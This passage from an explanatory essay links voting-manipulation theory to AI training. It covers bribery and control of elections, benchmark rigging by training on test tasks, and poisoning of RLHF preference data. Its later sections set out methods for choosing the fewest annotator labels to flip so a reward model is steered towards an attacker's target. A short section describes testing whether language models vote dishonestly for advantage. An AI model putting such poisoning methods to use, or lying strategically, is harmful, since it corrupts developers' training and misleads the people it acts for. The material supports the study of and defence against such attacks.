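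An electorate is single-peaked when the options lie on a line, for example from the most permissive content policy to the strictest, and voters prefer options closer to their own ideal point. This condition makes the median strategyproof. Faliszewski and co-authors showed in 2011 that it can also remove the NP-hardness of misreporting and control.

Adding voters under Copeland shows why. If preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option, so Copeland elects it. To make *p* win, the organiser counts the voters whose favourites lie on each side of *p*, then adds voters whose favourite is *p* or lies on the side with fewer voters, until the median voter's favourite is *p*. Counting therefore solves a problem that is NP-hard in general. The voters in the exact cover election could not fit on such a line, because they rank arbitrary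 triples above *p*. Annotators' judgments of how strict a policy should be may be roughly single-peaked, but judgments that weigh accuracy, tone and safety together need not be.

In August 2026, Koutecký and colleagues studied electorates so large that a single voter is a negligible part of the whole. Their model replaces individual voters with a continuous population divided into types, and the attacker can move any fraction of a type to a new ranking. Allowing fractions matters because problems are often much harder to solve when they require whole numbers.

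Many of the hard attacks become easy in this model, including deleting voters under Borda, bribing voters under Condorcet, and bribing voters with individual prices under Borda or any other rule that awards points by rank. Swap bribery under Borda also becomes easy if every swap costs the same. These attacks were therefore hard because the attacker had to bribe or delete whole voters, a restriction that matters less as the electorate grows. Swap bribery under Borda stays NP-hard if the price depends on the voter and on which two options change places, even when the attacker can bribe only one type of voter. That hardness comes from the prices, so it remains in a larger electorate. The overview by Koutecký and colleagues does not cover Copeland.

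**Experiments.** *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (Rothe and Schend, 2018) tested the protection by trying to control about 1.8 million generated elections, each with 4 to 128 voters and 4 to 128 options. In one set, every ranking was equally likely. In the other, about a third of the voters shared one ranking, another third shared a second, and the rest varied. When adding or deleting voters or options, the program could make up to a third as many changes as there were voters. It had a ten-minute limit on an ordinary desktop processor.

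The table gives some of the results for plurality, all for attacks that are NP-hard. The ranges cover the different sizes of election.

| Attack on plurality | Success, random rankings | Success, two main groups | Searches that ran out of time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adding options to make one win | 0–20% | 0–3% | 50% and 34% |
| Adding options to make one lose | 70–99% | 47–60% | 7% and 25% |
| Partitioning voters to make an option win | 0–54% | 0–13% | 24% and 23% |
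| Partitioning voters to make an option lose | 55–100% | 15–59% | 4% and 35% |

Stopping an option was usually possible and often quick. Rothe and Schend suggest that the intricate elections in the hardness proofs hardly ever arise at random. Attempts to make an option win succeeded much less often, but only partly because the search was hard. When the program searched for ways to partition voters in elections with two main groups and up to 32 options, it never ran out of time, so at least 87% of those elections had no successful partition.

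The success rates are lower limits, since a longer search could only find more attacks. But the elections were artificial, and few real attackers could change as much as the program could. The experiments therefore show that attacks can often be found even when the problem is NP-hard, but not how often real elections are vulnerable.

### What defenders of the approach reply

In 2008, Faliszewski and colleagues answered the objection that worst-case results are a poor guide to typical elections by arguing that worst-case study has to come first. If an attack is easy to compute in every case, there is no point in asking how often it is hard. And if researchers cannot prove that a problem is hard in the worst case, they have no hope of proving it hard on average. They also criticised the existing work on typical cases for relying on particular ways of generating random elections and on unproven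 assumptions.

The reply is a good argument about the order in which to do research. A rule with a fast attack for every election offers no computational protection, so the V entries in the table are useful warnings. But the reply does not show that the rules marked R prevent rigging, and the later experiments suggest that they often do not.

A better argument for defenders is that attackers lack information, a limit the standard model leaves out. In the doctoral thesis *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, Dey (2016) showed that planning a false ballot becomes hard under many common rules when the voter knows only part of the other voters' rankings. Bribery also stays hard under many rules if the briber can influence only people who would prefer the new result. These are still worst-case results, but they show that the attack remains hard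 in a more realistic model. Dey also found that detecting possible manipulation can be easy even where carrying it out is hard, which would help an organiser who checks the ballots afterwards.

### Language models as strategic voters

Another argument in the 2008 paper is much less convincing now. Faliszewski and colleagues suggested that many future votes would take place among software agents, which have no human intuition and cannot solve NP-hard problems. Current language models can reason about a voting rule in plain language, and write and run a program to search for a better ballot. If such models vote on behalf of people, or as a panel that judges other models' answers, it matters whether they vote dishonestly when that would get them a better result.

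*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether language models vote strategically. A model receives its own true ranking of the options, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and then casts a vote. The test has 600 elections with three to five options, under plurality, Borda, approval, instant runoff and Copeland. In half of them, the model could get a winner it ranks higher by casting a false ballot. The instructions also vary. One version asks for an honest vote, another asks for the best possible result, a third stresses the civic importance of honesty, and a fourth gives the model the role of an expert in voting theory.

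With five options there are only 120 possible rankings, so a program can try them all and find every profitable lie. Computing an attack is therefore no obstacle, and the test measures whether a model notices the opportunity and takes it.

The paper describes the design and gives reference points for later results, but does not report how any language model performed. A voter who picks a ballot at random gets a better result in 22% of the elections where lying can help. The figure ranges from 13% under Borda to 30% under instant runoff. A model would have to do clearly better than this before anyone could conclude that it was voting strategically.

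There is some evidence from simpler systems. As Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues recount, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six options. With limited information about the other ballots, the networks learned to exploit Borda relatively easily and instant runoff only with difficulty. Random ballots show the opposite order, succeeding less often under Borda than under instant runoff. One possible explanation is that profitable lies under Borda are rarer but follow a simple pattern, such as moving the strongest rival to the bottom. Since RLHF approximates Borda under ideal conditions, the finding gives more reason to worry about RLHF than the low success rate of random ballots does.

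### Paying for one comparison at a time

How hard bribery is to compute under Copeland depends on what each payment buys. A payment bought a whole ballot in the exact cover election, but in microbribery it reverses only a single comparison on a ballot. Faliszewski and colleagues found fast algorithms for microbribery when voters' preferences may be cyclic.

Their example has three voters and four options:

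| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | D | C | B | A |
| 3 | C | A | D | B |

C wins all three of its contests, A wins two, D wins one and B wins none. The briber wants A to win.

Each win can be treated as a token held by the winning option. The number of voters is odd, so there are no ties, and six contests give six tokens. Reversing a contest moves its token from the old winner to the new one. The weight of that move is the smallest number of individual comparisons that must change to reverse the majority.

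The algorithm tries each possible final score for A in turn. If the target is three, it lets no option finish with more than three tokens and looks for the cheapest set of moves that gives A exactly three. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, like finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network in which each road has a capacity and a toll. Here the goods are the tokens, and the tolls are the costs of reversing contests. To make sure A reaches its target, the algorithm adds a very high toll for every token that ends up with another option. Fast exact methods for such problems have existed for decades.

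In the example, moving one token from C to A gives A three tokens with the fewest reversals. C beats A by two votes to one, so it is enough to reverse the third voter's preference so that they prefer A to C. This leaves C with two tokens.

Buying whole ballots under Copeland stays NP-hard even when ballots may contain cycles, so allowing cyclic preferences does not by itself make bribery easy. It also matters whether the briber pays for whole ballots or for single comparisons. In the exact cover election, every useful voter came with a fixed bundle of three items, and the briber had to find bundles that fitted together. A microbriber can buy the items separately, so this search is unnecessary. With two reversals each against *u* and *v*, and one against each of the six items, *p* beats everyone for ten payments. Cycles help because the briber can reverse one comparison without keeping the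 rest of the ballot consistent with it.

The 2008 paper proves that microbribery to make an option win is easy if the number of voters is odd, or if a tie gives both sides either nothing or a full point. It leaves open the case of an even number of voters under the usual version of Copeland, where a tie is worth half a point. Microbribery to make an option lose is easy whatever a tie is worth. The algorithms also work if every comparison has its own price, but they do not cover voters who must submit consistent rankings.

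RLHF often collects its data in the same form, so computational hardness would probably do little to protect it from somebody who can change individual labels. Faliszewski and colleagues did not study this case, and the parallel is imperfect in several ways.

RLHF is closer to Borda than to Copeland. Reversing a label still moves one win from one response to another, so the calculation should be no harder. A larger difference is that the reward function generalises from a small sample of comparisons, so changing labels for one prompt may alter the scores of responses to other prompts. The flow method does not account for this.

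The comparison also fits less well when annotators submit whole rankings, as they did for InstructGPT. A briber who had to keep each ranking consistent would face the version of the problem that the 2008 paper leaves open. The algorithm also requires every comparison in the data as input. A developer or an annotation company has that information, but an outsider who pays a few annotators usually does not.

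## How many votes does an attacker need?

The price of an attack depends first on how close the vote is. The margin of victory is the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently. In the previous section's plurality vote on three policies, A had 40 votes, B had 35 and C had 25. The margin of victory is three, because if three of A's supporters switch to B, B leads A by 38 to 37. Making C win takes nine bribed voters. The margin of victory is therefore a minimum, and an attacker who wants a particular winner may have to pay much more.

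Unless a voting rule always picks the same winner, a single voter can change the result for some set of ballots, so knowing the worst case doesn't help here. It is more useful to ask how often a group of a given size could change the result.

### The square root of the electorate

Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, answered this for plurality, Borda, instant runoff, Copeland and several other rules. Suppose that *n* people vote independently on three or more options, and that every ranking is equally likely. For large *n*, the chance that some group of at most *B* voters could change the winner is of order

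$$\min\left\{\frac{B}{\sqrt{n}},\ 1\right\}$$

"Of order" means the chance lies between two fixed multiples of this expression. The result also holds if everyone in the group must prefer the new winner to the old one, so it covers organised lying as well as bribery. Before Xia's proof, the best known lower limit on a single liar's chance of changing the winner under Borda or instant runoff was of order 1/*n*⁶⁷, which is practically zero.

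The square root comes from the way random votes cancel out. If 10,001 people each toss a coin to choose between two policies, the winner's lead is usually around 100 votes, not several thousand. Ten people who switch sides can overturn a lead of up to 19, and leads that small are fairly common. Xia's theorem is about three or more options, but with two options the exact chances are easy to calculate:

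| Voters tossing coins | 1 voter could change the winner | 10 voters could | 100 voters could |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,001 | 5% | 47% | almost always |
| 10,001 | 1.6% | 16% | 95% |
| 1,000,001 | 0.16% | 1.6% | 16% |

With 10,000 voters, Xia's expression gives 0.01 for a group of one, 0.1 for a group of ten and 1 for a group of a hundred. When there are two options, the true chance for a small group is about 1.6 times the expression. With more options, nobody knows the multiple in general, and Xia warns that the constants may grow exponentially with the number of options. So a developer can't conclude from the theorem that ten bribed annotators among 10,000 have a 10% chance of mattering, but the theorem does imply that with four times as many annotators, the same ten would matter about half as often.

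The share of voters needed to swing an election therefore falls as the electorate grows. It is 1% of 10,000 voters (100 people) but 0.01% of 100 million voters (10,000 people).

These results assume an evenly divided public. If each of the 10,001 voters chose policy A with a probability of 51% instead of 50%, ten switchers could change the result about 2% of the time, down from 16%. At 60%, A would lead by about 2,000 votes and an attacker would need about a thousand bribes. Xia's general theorem lets an adversary pick a different distribution for each voter's ranking from a given set, as long as every ranking keeps some minimum probability. The square-root expression is then an upper bound, up to a constant factor, on the chance that the attacker can change the result. The chance reaches that order if the adversary can mix the distributions into an even split, but it can be exponentially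 small if every available mixture clearly favours one option.

An attacker who wants the least popular option to win is much less likely to succeed than one who only wants to change the winner. Under Borda, plurality and most other rules that award points by rank, Xia found that the chance is of order (*B*/√*n*)^(*m*−1), where *B* is the number of liars, *n* the number of voters and *m* the number of options. With four options and ten liars among 10,000 voters, that expression is 0.001, compared with 0.1 for changing the winner to anything else. The last-placed option can win only if it trails every rival by a gap small enough for the liars to close, which rarely happens by chance.

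### When some votes are already corrupt

The theorem assumes that people vote independently, but annotators who work for the same agency and read the same instructions don't, and some of them may have been bribed before the count. Xia therefore added a second adversary, who sees the ballots and may alter a fixed share of them, however small. With this adversary, if an even split is possible, the chance that a group can change the result is of constant order, meaning it no longer shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

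A fixed share of the electorate grows faster than its square root. One per cent of 10,000 voters is 100, which equals the square root, while one per cent of a million is 10,000, ten times the square root. In a large enough electorate, an adversary who corrupts a fixed share of the ballots therefore controls at least as many votes as a coalition of square-root size.

A bigger sample helps against an attacker who can afford only 50 bribes, but it may not help against one who can bribe one annotator in fifty. If a developer doubles its workforce by hiring from the same compromised agency, the number of bought votes also doubles, while the random part of the lead grows by only about 41%. A close contest therefore becomes easier to swing.

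### What one lie is worth

An attacker can also look for votes that affect the result more than others. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (2026), Berker, Conitzer and colleagues compare the effect of a lie with that of extra honest votes. They imagine a voter who can either work out her best false ballot or drive like-minded neighbours to the polls. The "manipulation leverage" of a voting rule is the number of neighbours she needs, in the worst case, to guarantee a result at least as good for her as her best lie would produce.

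Their example has four options. With 101 voters, it looks like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | D | A | B | C |
| 25 | B | C | D | A |
| 25 | C | D | A | B |
| 49 | D | C | B | A |

Under Borda, D wins with 225 points to C's 224, and B and A are far behind. D is Alice's last choice. If she moves C to the top of her ballot, C gains two points and wins. If she votes honestly instead, each additional neighbour who casts the same ballot gives C one point and D none. One such neighbour produces a tie and two make C the winner, so her lie helps C as much as two additional honest votes would.

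Instant runoff also elects D when Alice votes honestly. It eliminates A, then C, and D beats B in the final round. Alice's lie works here too. If she puts C at the top of her ballot, the rule eliminates A and then B, whose 25 supporters move to C, and C beats D by 51 to 50. But honest neighbours are of little use to her. With fewer than 24 of them, the rule still eliminates A first and D still wins. With more than 24, A survives the first elimination, which leaves B and C tied for last place. If the tie-break removes C, D wins. Alice can be certain of a better result only with 100 neighbours, when the people who vote like her form a majority.

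Extra honest votes can backfire under instant runoff. Berker and colleagues give another example, with 27 voters and five options, in which one voter's honest ballot gets her fourth choice and a dishonest one gets her third. Adding two to six copies of her honest ballot would make her second choice win, but adding eight to eighteen would make her last choice win. Her favourite wins only with about twenty or more. This is why the leverage is defined as the number of copies needed to guarantee a good result even if more people vote.

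The table below gives the leverage for *n* voters and *m* options. Maximin picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. Under veto, each voter names one option to reject, and the option with the fewest rejections wins.

| Rule | Honest votes one lie can be worth | With 101 voters and four options |
|---|---|---:|
| Borda | *m* − 2 | 2 |
| Plurality | (*n* − 1)/2, rounded up | 50 |
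| Maximin | about (*m* − 2)*n*/(*m* − 1) | about 67 |
| Copeland | *n* − 2 or *n* − 1 | 99 or 100 |
| Instant runoff | *n* − 1 | 100 |
| Veto | no limit | no limit |

To see where the plurality figure comes from, suppose Alice is the only supporter of A, and the other 100 voters are split evenly between B and C, with ties going to C. Alice can elect B, her second choice, by voting for B. To do as well honestly, she must raise A's total from one vote to 51, which takes 50 neighbours. Under veto, there is no limit to how many neighbours she might need, because an honest ballot treats her first and second choices alike. However many neighbours she brings, they can't help her favourite overtake her second choice, but she can do that herself by falsely rejecting her second choice.

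Borda's figure follows from the limits on how far one ballot can put C ahead of D. If Alice prefers C to D, her honest ballot puts C ahead by at least one point, and no ballot can put C ahead by more than *m* − 1. A lie can therefore add at most *m* − 2 points to C's margin over D, while each honest neighbour adds at least one.

Copeland does badly on this measure, although it resists every constructive attack in the complexity table. More generally, Berker and colleagues proved that any neutral rule (one that treats all options alike) that looks only at which option wins each head-to-head contest, not by how much, has a leverage of at least *n* − 2. A narrow majority counts for as much as a large one under such a rule, so a single vote that decides a close contest can outweigh many others.

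Borda also does better when every voter has Alice's choice between lying with a single vote and being honest and receiving *k* extra votes. Under Borda, with *k* = *m* − 2, honesty is at least as good as lying whatever the others do. Under plurality, instant runoff or Copeland, no *k* guarantees this, even with three voters. If the three voters' preferences form a cycle and all are honest, one of them gets their third choice or worse. That voter can instead copy the ballot of the person whose favourite is their own second choice. That ballot then has a majority of one, so the second choice wins.

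### Why no rule beats Borda

Berker and colleagues then proved that Borda's figure is the best possible limit on leverage that holds for electorates of every size, among rules that treat all voters alike and let every option win in some election. For any such rule, that limit is at least *m* − 2. They found the proof through repeated exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and then largely rewrote it.

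Borda illustrates why. A ballot that ranks A, B, C, D puts A one point ahead of B, B one ahead of C, and C one ahead of D. These leads add up, so A is three points ahead of D. Some comparisons therefore count three times as much as others, and a liar gains by ranking the two options that matter first and last. The proof shows that something similar happens under every rule the theorem covers. Near elections in which all *m* options are close to winning, some ballot must count at least *m* − 1 times as much on a pair of options as another ballot that ranks that pair in the same order.

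The theorem strengthens the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which proves only that profitable lies exist. But Borda is one of the worse rules by other measures. Several earlier studies counted how often a voter can gain by lying and found Borda more manipulable than its rivals. When critics raised the problem in the 18th century, Borda himself replied that his scheme was "only intended for honest men". These studies are compatible with the theorem, because opportunities to lie under Borda may be common while each one is worth only a few honest votes.

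Low leverage does not protect against bribery either. In the example with 101 voters, D leads by a single point, so a briber needs only one ballot. The voter who ranks D first and C last is an especially good target, since swapping the two on that ballot shifts the gap by six points and puts C ahead. One rewritten Borda ballot can shift the gap between two options by up to 2(*m* − 1) points, so a bribe can shift more points as the list of options grows, though the gaps to be closed usually grow too.

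### More responses than people

Borda's leverage of *m* − 2 is a good guarantee for a public consultation. If 1,001 people rank 20 principles, a lie is worth at most 18 honest votes under Borda, compared with up to 500 under plurality and 1,000 under instant runoff. In RLHF, plurality can have the lower leverage. With 40 annotators, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, a lie under plurality is worth at most 20 honest votes, so Borda does better only if there are fewer than 22 options. A chatbot can write far more than 22 different answers to almost any question, and if *m* counts all of them, the Borda guarantee is too weak to be useful.

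It is not obvious, however, that *m* should count every possible response. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time and could reorder only those. If several people ranked the same nine responses and the developer added up the points, one dishonest vote would count for at most seven honest ones. The unlimited number of other possible responses would matter only through how the reward function generalises, which Berker and colleagues don't model.

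Judging in pairs creates a problem that doesn't arise in the theory of complete rankings. Suppose an annotator prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, and knows that *a* and *b* are close. The developer asks only about *b* and *c*. A false answer denies *b* a win, which may be enough for *a* to finish first. No number of honest answers to that question from like-minded annotators could have the same effect, because each would give *b* another win. Borda's low leverage can therefore disappear when each person judges only part of the list.

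Berker and colleagues name AI alignment and evaluation among the settings where options may far outnumber voters, and they leave open whether some other rule would do better there. Their impossibility theorem doesn't rule out one whose leverage grows slowly with the electorate, say as √*n*, but nobody has found one. With 10,000 voters, such a rule would have lower leverage than Borda for any list of more than 102 options. Their results cover only voters who lie alone. When groups lie together, the leverage of some rules, including Copeland, can be infinite.

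### Training on the test as bribery

Researchers have used real data to count how many votes an attacker would need in one area of AI, benchmarking. A benchmark is a set of test tasks for AI models, and a model's place on the benchmark's leaderboard can affect how many customers it attracts. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the competing models by their scores. A developer that wants its model to rank first can cheat by training it on some of the tasks.

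This is shift bribery, because training on a task lifts the developer's model in that task's ranking and leaves the other models in the same order. It is a special case in which the developer pays a fixed cost for each task, no matter how many places the model climbs. Moving the model to the top therefore costs no more than moving it up one place. The match with shift bribery is exact for any rule that uses only the rankings and never penalises a model for moving up.

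Existing results on shift bribery therefore apply directly. Choosing the cheapest set of tasks is NP-hard under Borda. It is also NP-hard under the mean win rate, because that ranks models in the same order as Borda when no models tie. The problem is NP-hard even if every task costs the same.

That hardness offers no real protection here. When costs are equal, a known fast algorithm finds a set of tasks at most one and a half times the minimum size, plus one. Gordienko and colleagues used standard software for whole-number optimisation to calculate the exact minimum for every model in two large benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tasks, with results for 4,507 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. MMLU has questions in 57 subjects, with results for 22 models. The calculation assumed that a model gets a perfect score on any task it has trained on and that its other scores don't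 change.

The table shows how many tasks a developer would have to include for their model to reach first place, taking the median across models. Under pairwise majority, the model must do at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks.

| Rule for combining the tasks | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 | MMLU, of 57 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean score | 13 (54%) | 16 (28%) |
| Median score | 12 (50%) | 23 (40%) |
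| Pairwise majority | 12 (50%) | 29 (51%) |
| Mean win rate | 22 (92%) | 44.5 (78%) |

The mean win rate was by far the hardest to rig on both benchmarks. This held when Gordienko and colleagues kept only the best model from each Hugging Face account, to stop near-identical uploads from dominating the figures.

A typical model is far from first place, though, and the developers with the most to gain usually have models close to it. With up to ten tasks, a developer could put 19% of the models first on BIG-Bench Hard under the mean score, 15% under the median, 6% under pairwise majority and 3% under the mean win rate. With up to five tasks, the share was about 1% or less under every rule. So the choice of rule matters less for a strong model that is already close to first place.

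### Why the median does poorly

The median resists extreme values and is strategyproof for voters on a scale, but this attack never requires changing more than about half the votes. A model tops the leaderboard if its median score matches the best median among its rivals. On BIG-Bench Hard, as Gordienko and colleagues define the median, that means reaching the best rival median on 12 of the 24 tasks, however low the scores on the other 12. A developer therefore never needs to raise more than 12 scores, and a typical developer needs to raise all 12 because its model starts below that figure on every task. Pairwise majority has a similar limit for each rival, because winning half the tasks is enough.

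The mean fails in a different way. A weak score has a lot of room to rise, so a few tasks can add many points. Suppose a model scores 40% on each of 24 tasks and the leader averages 70%. The developer must gain 720 percentage points in total. Raising one task from 40% to 100% adds 60, so 12 tasks are enough. The median was harder to rig than the mean on MMLU because the median gives no extra credit for raising a score far above the level needed.

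Under the mean win rate, every task the developer leaves alone still pulls down the model's average. If the same model beats half the field on each task and the leader beats 95%, the model trails by an average of 45 points. Training on a task adds only 50 points to the model's win rate there, because a perfect score is worth no more than first place. The developer therefore has to train on 22 of the 24 tasks to close the gap.

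The drawback of this protection is that the mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, so adding or removing a competitor can change the order of the rest. Stanford's HELM evaluations had used the mean win rate, but partly for this reason, the team chose the mean score for a new leaderboard in 2025.

### What changes when the voters are people

The benchmark figures don't support the idea that an attacker would have to bribe most of the annotators to redirect a model. One might expect this because RLHF approximates Borda under ideal conditions, and Borda gives the same order as the mean win rate.

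The developer in this study can only move its own model up, while a bribed annotator can also push rivals down. In the example where the leader has a win rate of 95%, the developer needs 22 tasks to move its model to the top. If an attacker could also put the leader last on each task it bought, eight tasks would be enough to overtake that leader. The attacker would also have to overtake other strong models, but it could push them down on the same ballots.

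The starting positions also differ. Gordienko and colleagues asked what it would take to put each model first, including thousands with no realistic claim to first place. Someone who wants to influence an AI system's values may only want to change the result on a question that already divides people. A single ballot can then decide the outcome under Borda, as it did in the 101-voter election.

A leaderboard also publishes every score, so the developer can calculate the cheapest attack in advance. An outsider who bribes annotators usually can't, which helps the defender because the outsider would have to buy more votes than the minimum to be confident of success.

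Finally, the calculation assumes that training on one task leaves the scores on all others unchanged. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that leaked test data may help less than the calculation assumes and may even harm performance on other tasks. A reward function, however, is meant to generalise from labelled cases to unlabelled ones, so a bought label affects its scores on other cases just as honest labels do.

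## How cheaply can bribed annotators redirect a trained model?

Researchers who study data poisoning (tampering with training data) have worked out what it costs to redirect a model by changing annotators' choices. The attack closest to bribery is label flipping, in which the attacker reverses some labels (the recorded choices between two responses) but leaves the prompts and responses alone. This is microbribery, with a price for each comparison, except that the attacker wants to control a whole reward function rather than just pick a winner.

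### The cheapest set of flips

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked how few labels an attacker must flip to make the developer's own training produce the attacker's target reward function, perhaps one that favours long answers.

In their model, a neural network turns each response into a list of numbers called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. If the features stay fixed, training only has to choose the weights. The best fit then meets a condition much like the one behind the Borda result, where the wins that the model predicted for each option had to match its actual wins. Here there is one total for each feature instead of one for each option. Let *dᵢ* be the list of feature differences between the two responses in comparison *i*, let *yᵢ* be 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost,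 and let *w* be the weights. At the best fit,

$$\sum_i d_i\,\sigma(w\cdot d_i)=\sum_i d_i\,y_i$$

The labels matter only through the totals on the right. Two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward function, even if they differ on thousands of comparisons. The attacker therefore looks for the cheapest changes that give the right totals:

$$\min_z \sum_i |z_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i d_i z_i = T,\qquad 0\le y_i+z_i\le 1$$

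Here *zᵢ* is the change to label *i*, and *T* is the change in the totals that the target requires. Although the weights depend on the labels in a complicated way, the totals are plain sums, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve for very large datasets. If some comparisons cost more to buy than others, each term in the first sum is multiplied by its price. With other measures of cost, the problem is still convex, so any plan that no small adjustment can improve is the best plan overall.

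### One feature and ten comparisons

Suppose the reward depends on a single feature, formality, and the more formal response won all ten comparisons. The difference in formality was 0.1 in nine of them and 1 in the tenth, so the differences add up to 1.9. A model that ignored formality would predict half of that, 0.95. The actual total is higher, so the model learns to reward formality.

If a briber flips only the tenth label, the total falls to 0.9. That is below 0.95, so the fitted weight on formality changes from positive to slightly negative, at about −0.18. If the briber flips the other nine labels instead, the total falls only to 1.0 and the weight stays positive, at about 0.18.

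Suppose the attacker had planned to flip the nine labels, which would lower the total by 0.9. Changing only the tenth label, by 0.9 of a flip, has the same effect and uses a tenth as many flips. No plan can use fewer, because no label can move the total by more than 1 per flip. With one feature, this minimum equals the lower bound that Kusaka and colleagues proved, which is the required change divided by the largest feature difference. Their upper bound comes from a plan that spreads the change over all the comparisons in proportion to their feature differences. Here that plan takes about 1.57 flips.

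With many features, one can bound the minimum cost by taking any plan that reaches the target and removing whatever has no effect on the totals. If the remaining changes are *pᵢ*, the minimum cost is at least the sum of their squares divided by their largest absolute value. It is at most the sum of their absolute values, as long as every altered label stays between 0 and 1. If some labels fall outside that range, blending these changes with the original plan gives the upper bound. On synthetic data, the lower bound and the sum of the absolute values differed by a factor of three or four.

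### Why few features make attacks cheap

The attacker has to get one total right for each feature and can adjust one label for each comparison. With 10 features and 1,000 comparisons, many sets of changes produce the same ten totals, and the attacker can pick the cheapest. If there are as many features as comparisons, each comparison may have an effect that no combination of the others can reproduce, in which case the attacker has no cheaper substitute for the original plan.

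Kusaka and colleagues proved that adding features to a fixed set never makes an attack cheaper. In their synthetic tests, savings appeared once the comparisons outnumbered the features by about five to one. Collecting more comparisons therefore has a drawback, because it gives the attacker a wider choice of labels to buy. The number of labels the attacker must flip may not fall, however, since a larger dataset also has larger totals to move.

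### Results with language models

For their main experiments, Kusaka and colleagues took an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers, and used the linear programme to find a cheaper version. They then trained three language models by direct preference optimisation on the original labels and on the labels altered by each attack. The table shows how much longer the answers became.

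| Dataset and model | Features | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons)** | | | | |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| **HH-RLHF (160,800 comparisons)** | | | | |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
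| Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

As the theory predicts, the savings were larger on the larger dataset and for models with fewer features. The method saved nothing on a third dataset, where every model had more features than there were training comparisons.

For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the reduction is from about 8,040 flipped labels to 5,600. But the smaller attack had only half the effect, so the 30% reduction does not compare equally effective attacks. The original attack was set to flip 5% of the labels, so the experiment shows that flipping a few per cent can be enough to change a model's style, but not the smallest share that would be enough.

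Changing a model's behaviour on one topic may require altering only the comparisons about that topic. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) studied a dishonest training platform that flips labels only in comparisons related to hate speech, and report that this steered language models towards the behaviour the user was trying to remove. Flipping a quarter of the relevant labels lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 63.7% and another's from 66.7% to 65.6%. Even flipping all of them lowered accuracy by only 6.7 and 3.3 points, respectively. A developer who checks only overall accuracy could easily attribute such a drop to ordinary disagreement among annotators.

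### When labels must be whole

If only one person judges each comparison, an attacker cannot flip part of a label. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) therefore studies whole flips, for direct preference optimisation with fixed features. The analysis starts from the gradient, which describes how strongly and in which direction the data push the model's weights. Training stops when the pushes balance. Flipping a given label changes the total push by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the current weights are. To make training stop at a target set of weights, the attacker must choose flips whose combined effect cancels the push from the original data at those weights.

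Deciding whether any set of flips achieves this is NP-hard. A single flip changes the totals for many features at once, so the attacker has to find a combination of flips whose changes add up correctly, as in the exact cover election. Here too, an approximate solution may be enough, such as one found by rounding the solution to the linear programme.

Yang and colleagues also proved limits that hold for any attacker. If no flip can change the push by more than a certain amount, the attacker needs at least as many flips as the size of the required change divided by that amount. The limit is stricter when the flips point in different directions. A hundred flips of strength 1 can produce a combined change of 100 if they all point the same way, but only 10 if they are at right angles to one another. A developer who knew the attacker's target could use such limits to prove that a given number of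 flips is too few.

Yang and colleagues ran small experiments on comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. They defined the target as the result of a known set of flips, which guaranteed that it could be reached. With 50 comparisons and seven flips, both of their search methods recovered the exact set, the faster one in well under a millisecond. The test shows that such attacks can be easy to find, but it does not show how many flips a realistic change of values would take.

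An attacker can also add new comparisons, which is closer to adding voters than to bribing them. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to enforce a chosen behaviour. According to Yang and colleagues, this number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. As with bribes, more honest data therefore helps only if the attacker is limited to a fixed number of comparisons rather than a fixed share of the dataset.

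### What the calculations assume

Kusaka and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features, sees every label and can change any of them. Someone who bribes annotators can change only the labels those annotators produce. If 40 people shared the work on HH-RLHF equally, each would judge about 4,000 comparisons, so two of them would produce more than the 5,600 labels in the cheaper attack. But the labels worth buying would probably be spread across nearly all 40 people. A briber with two annotators could change only the labels on the comparisons those two received, and might be unable to reach the target.

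A less ambitious attacker who only wants more formality doesn't need to see the other annotators' labels, because a flip pushes training in the same direction whatever they answered. Without those labels, though, the attacker can't tell how many flips will be enough.

Developers usually train the whole network, which changes its features during training. In the language-model experiments above, Kusaka and colleagues calculated the flips from the initial features and then trained the whole model, and the attack still worked. In theory, adaptable features could make attacks much cheaper, because in the worst case the attacker has to get only one total right instead of thousands. Training might still not reach the attacker's target, depending on where it starts and how it proceeds. Kusaka and colleagues think this worst case may be too pessimistic for planning a defence.

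The linear programme always has a cheapest solution with no more fractional labels than features. But with thousands of features, fractional labels can still make up a large part of a plan with 5,600 flips. Rounding them may be one reason the cheaper attacks on HH-RLHF were weaker.

### Repeating labels and limiting annotators

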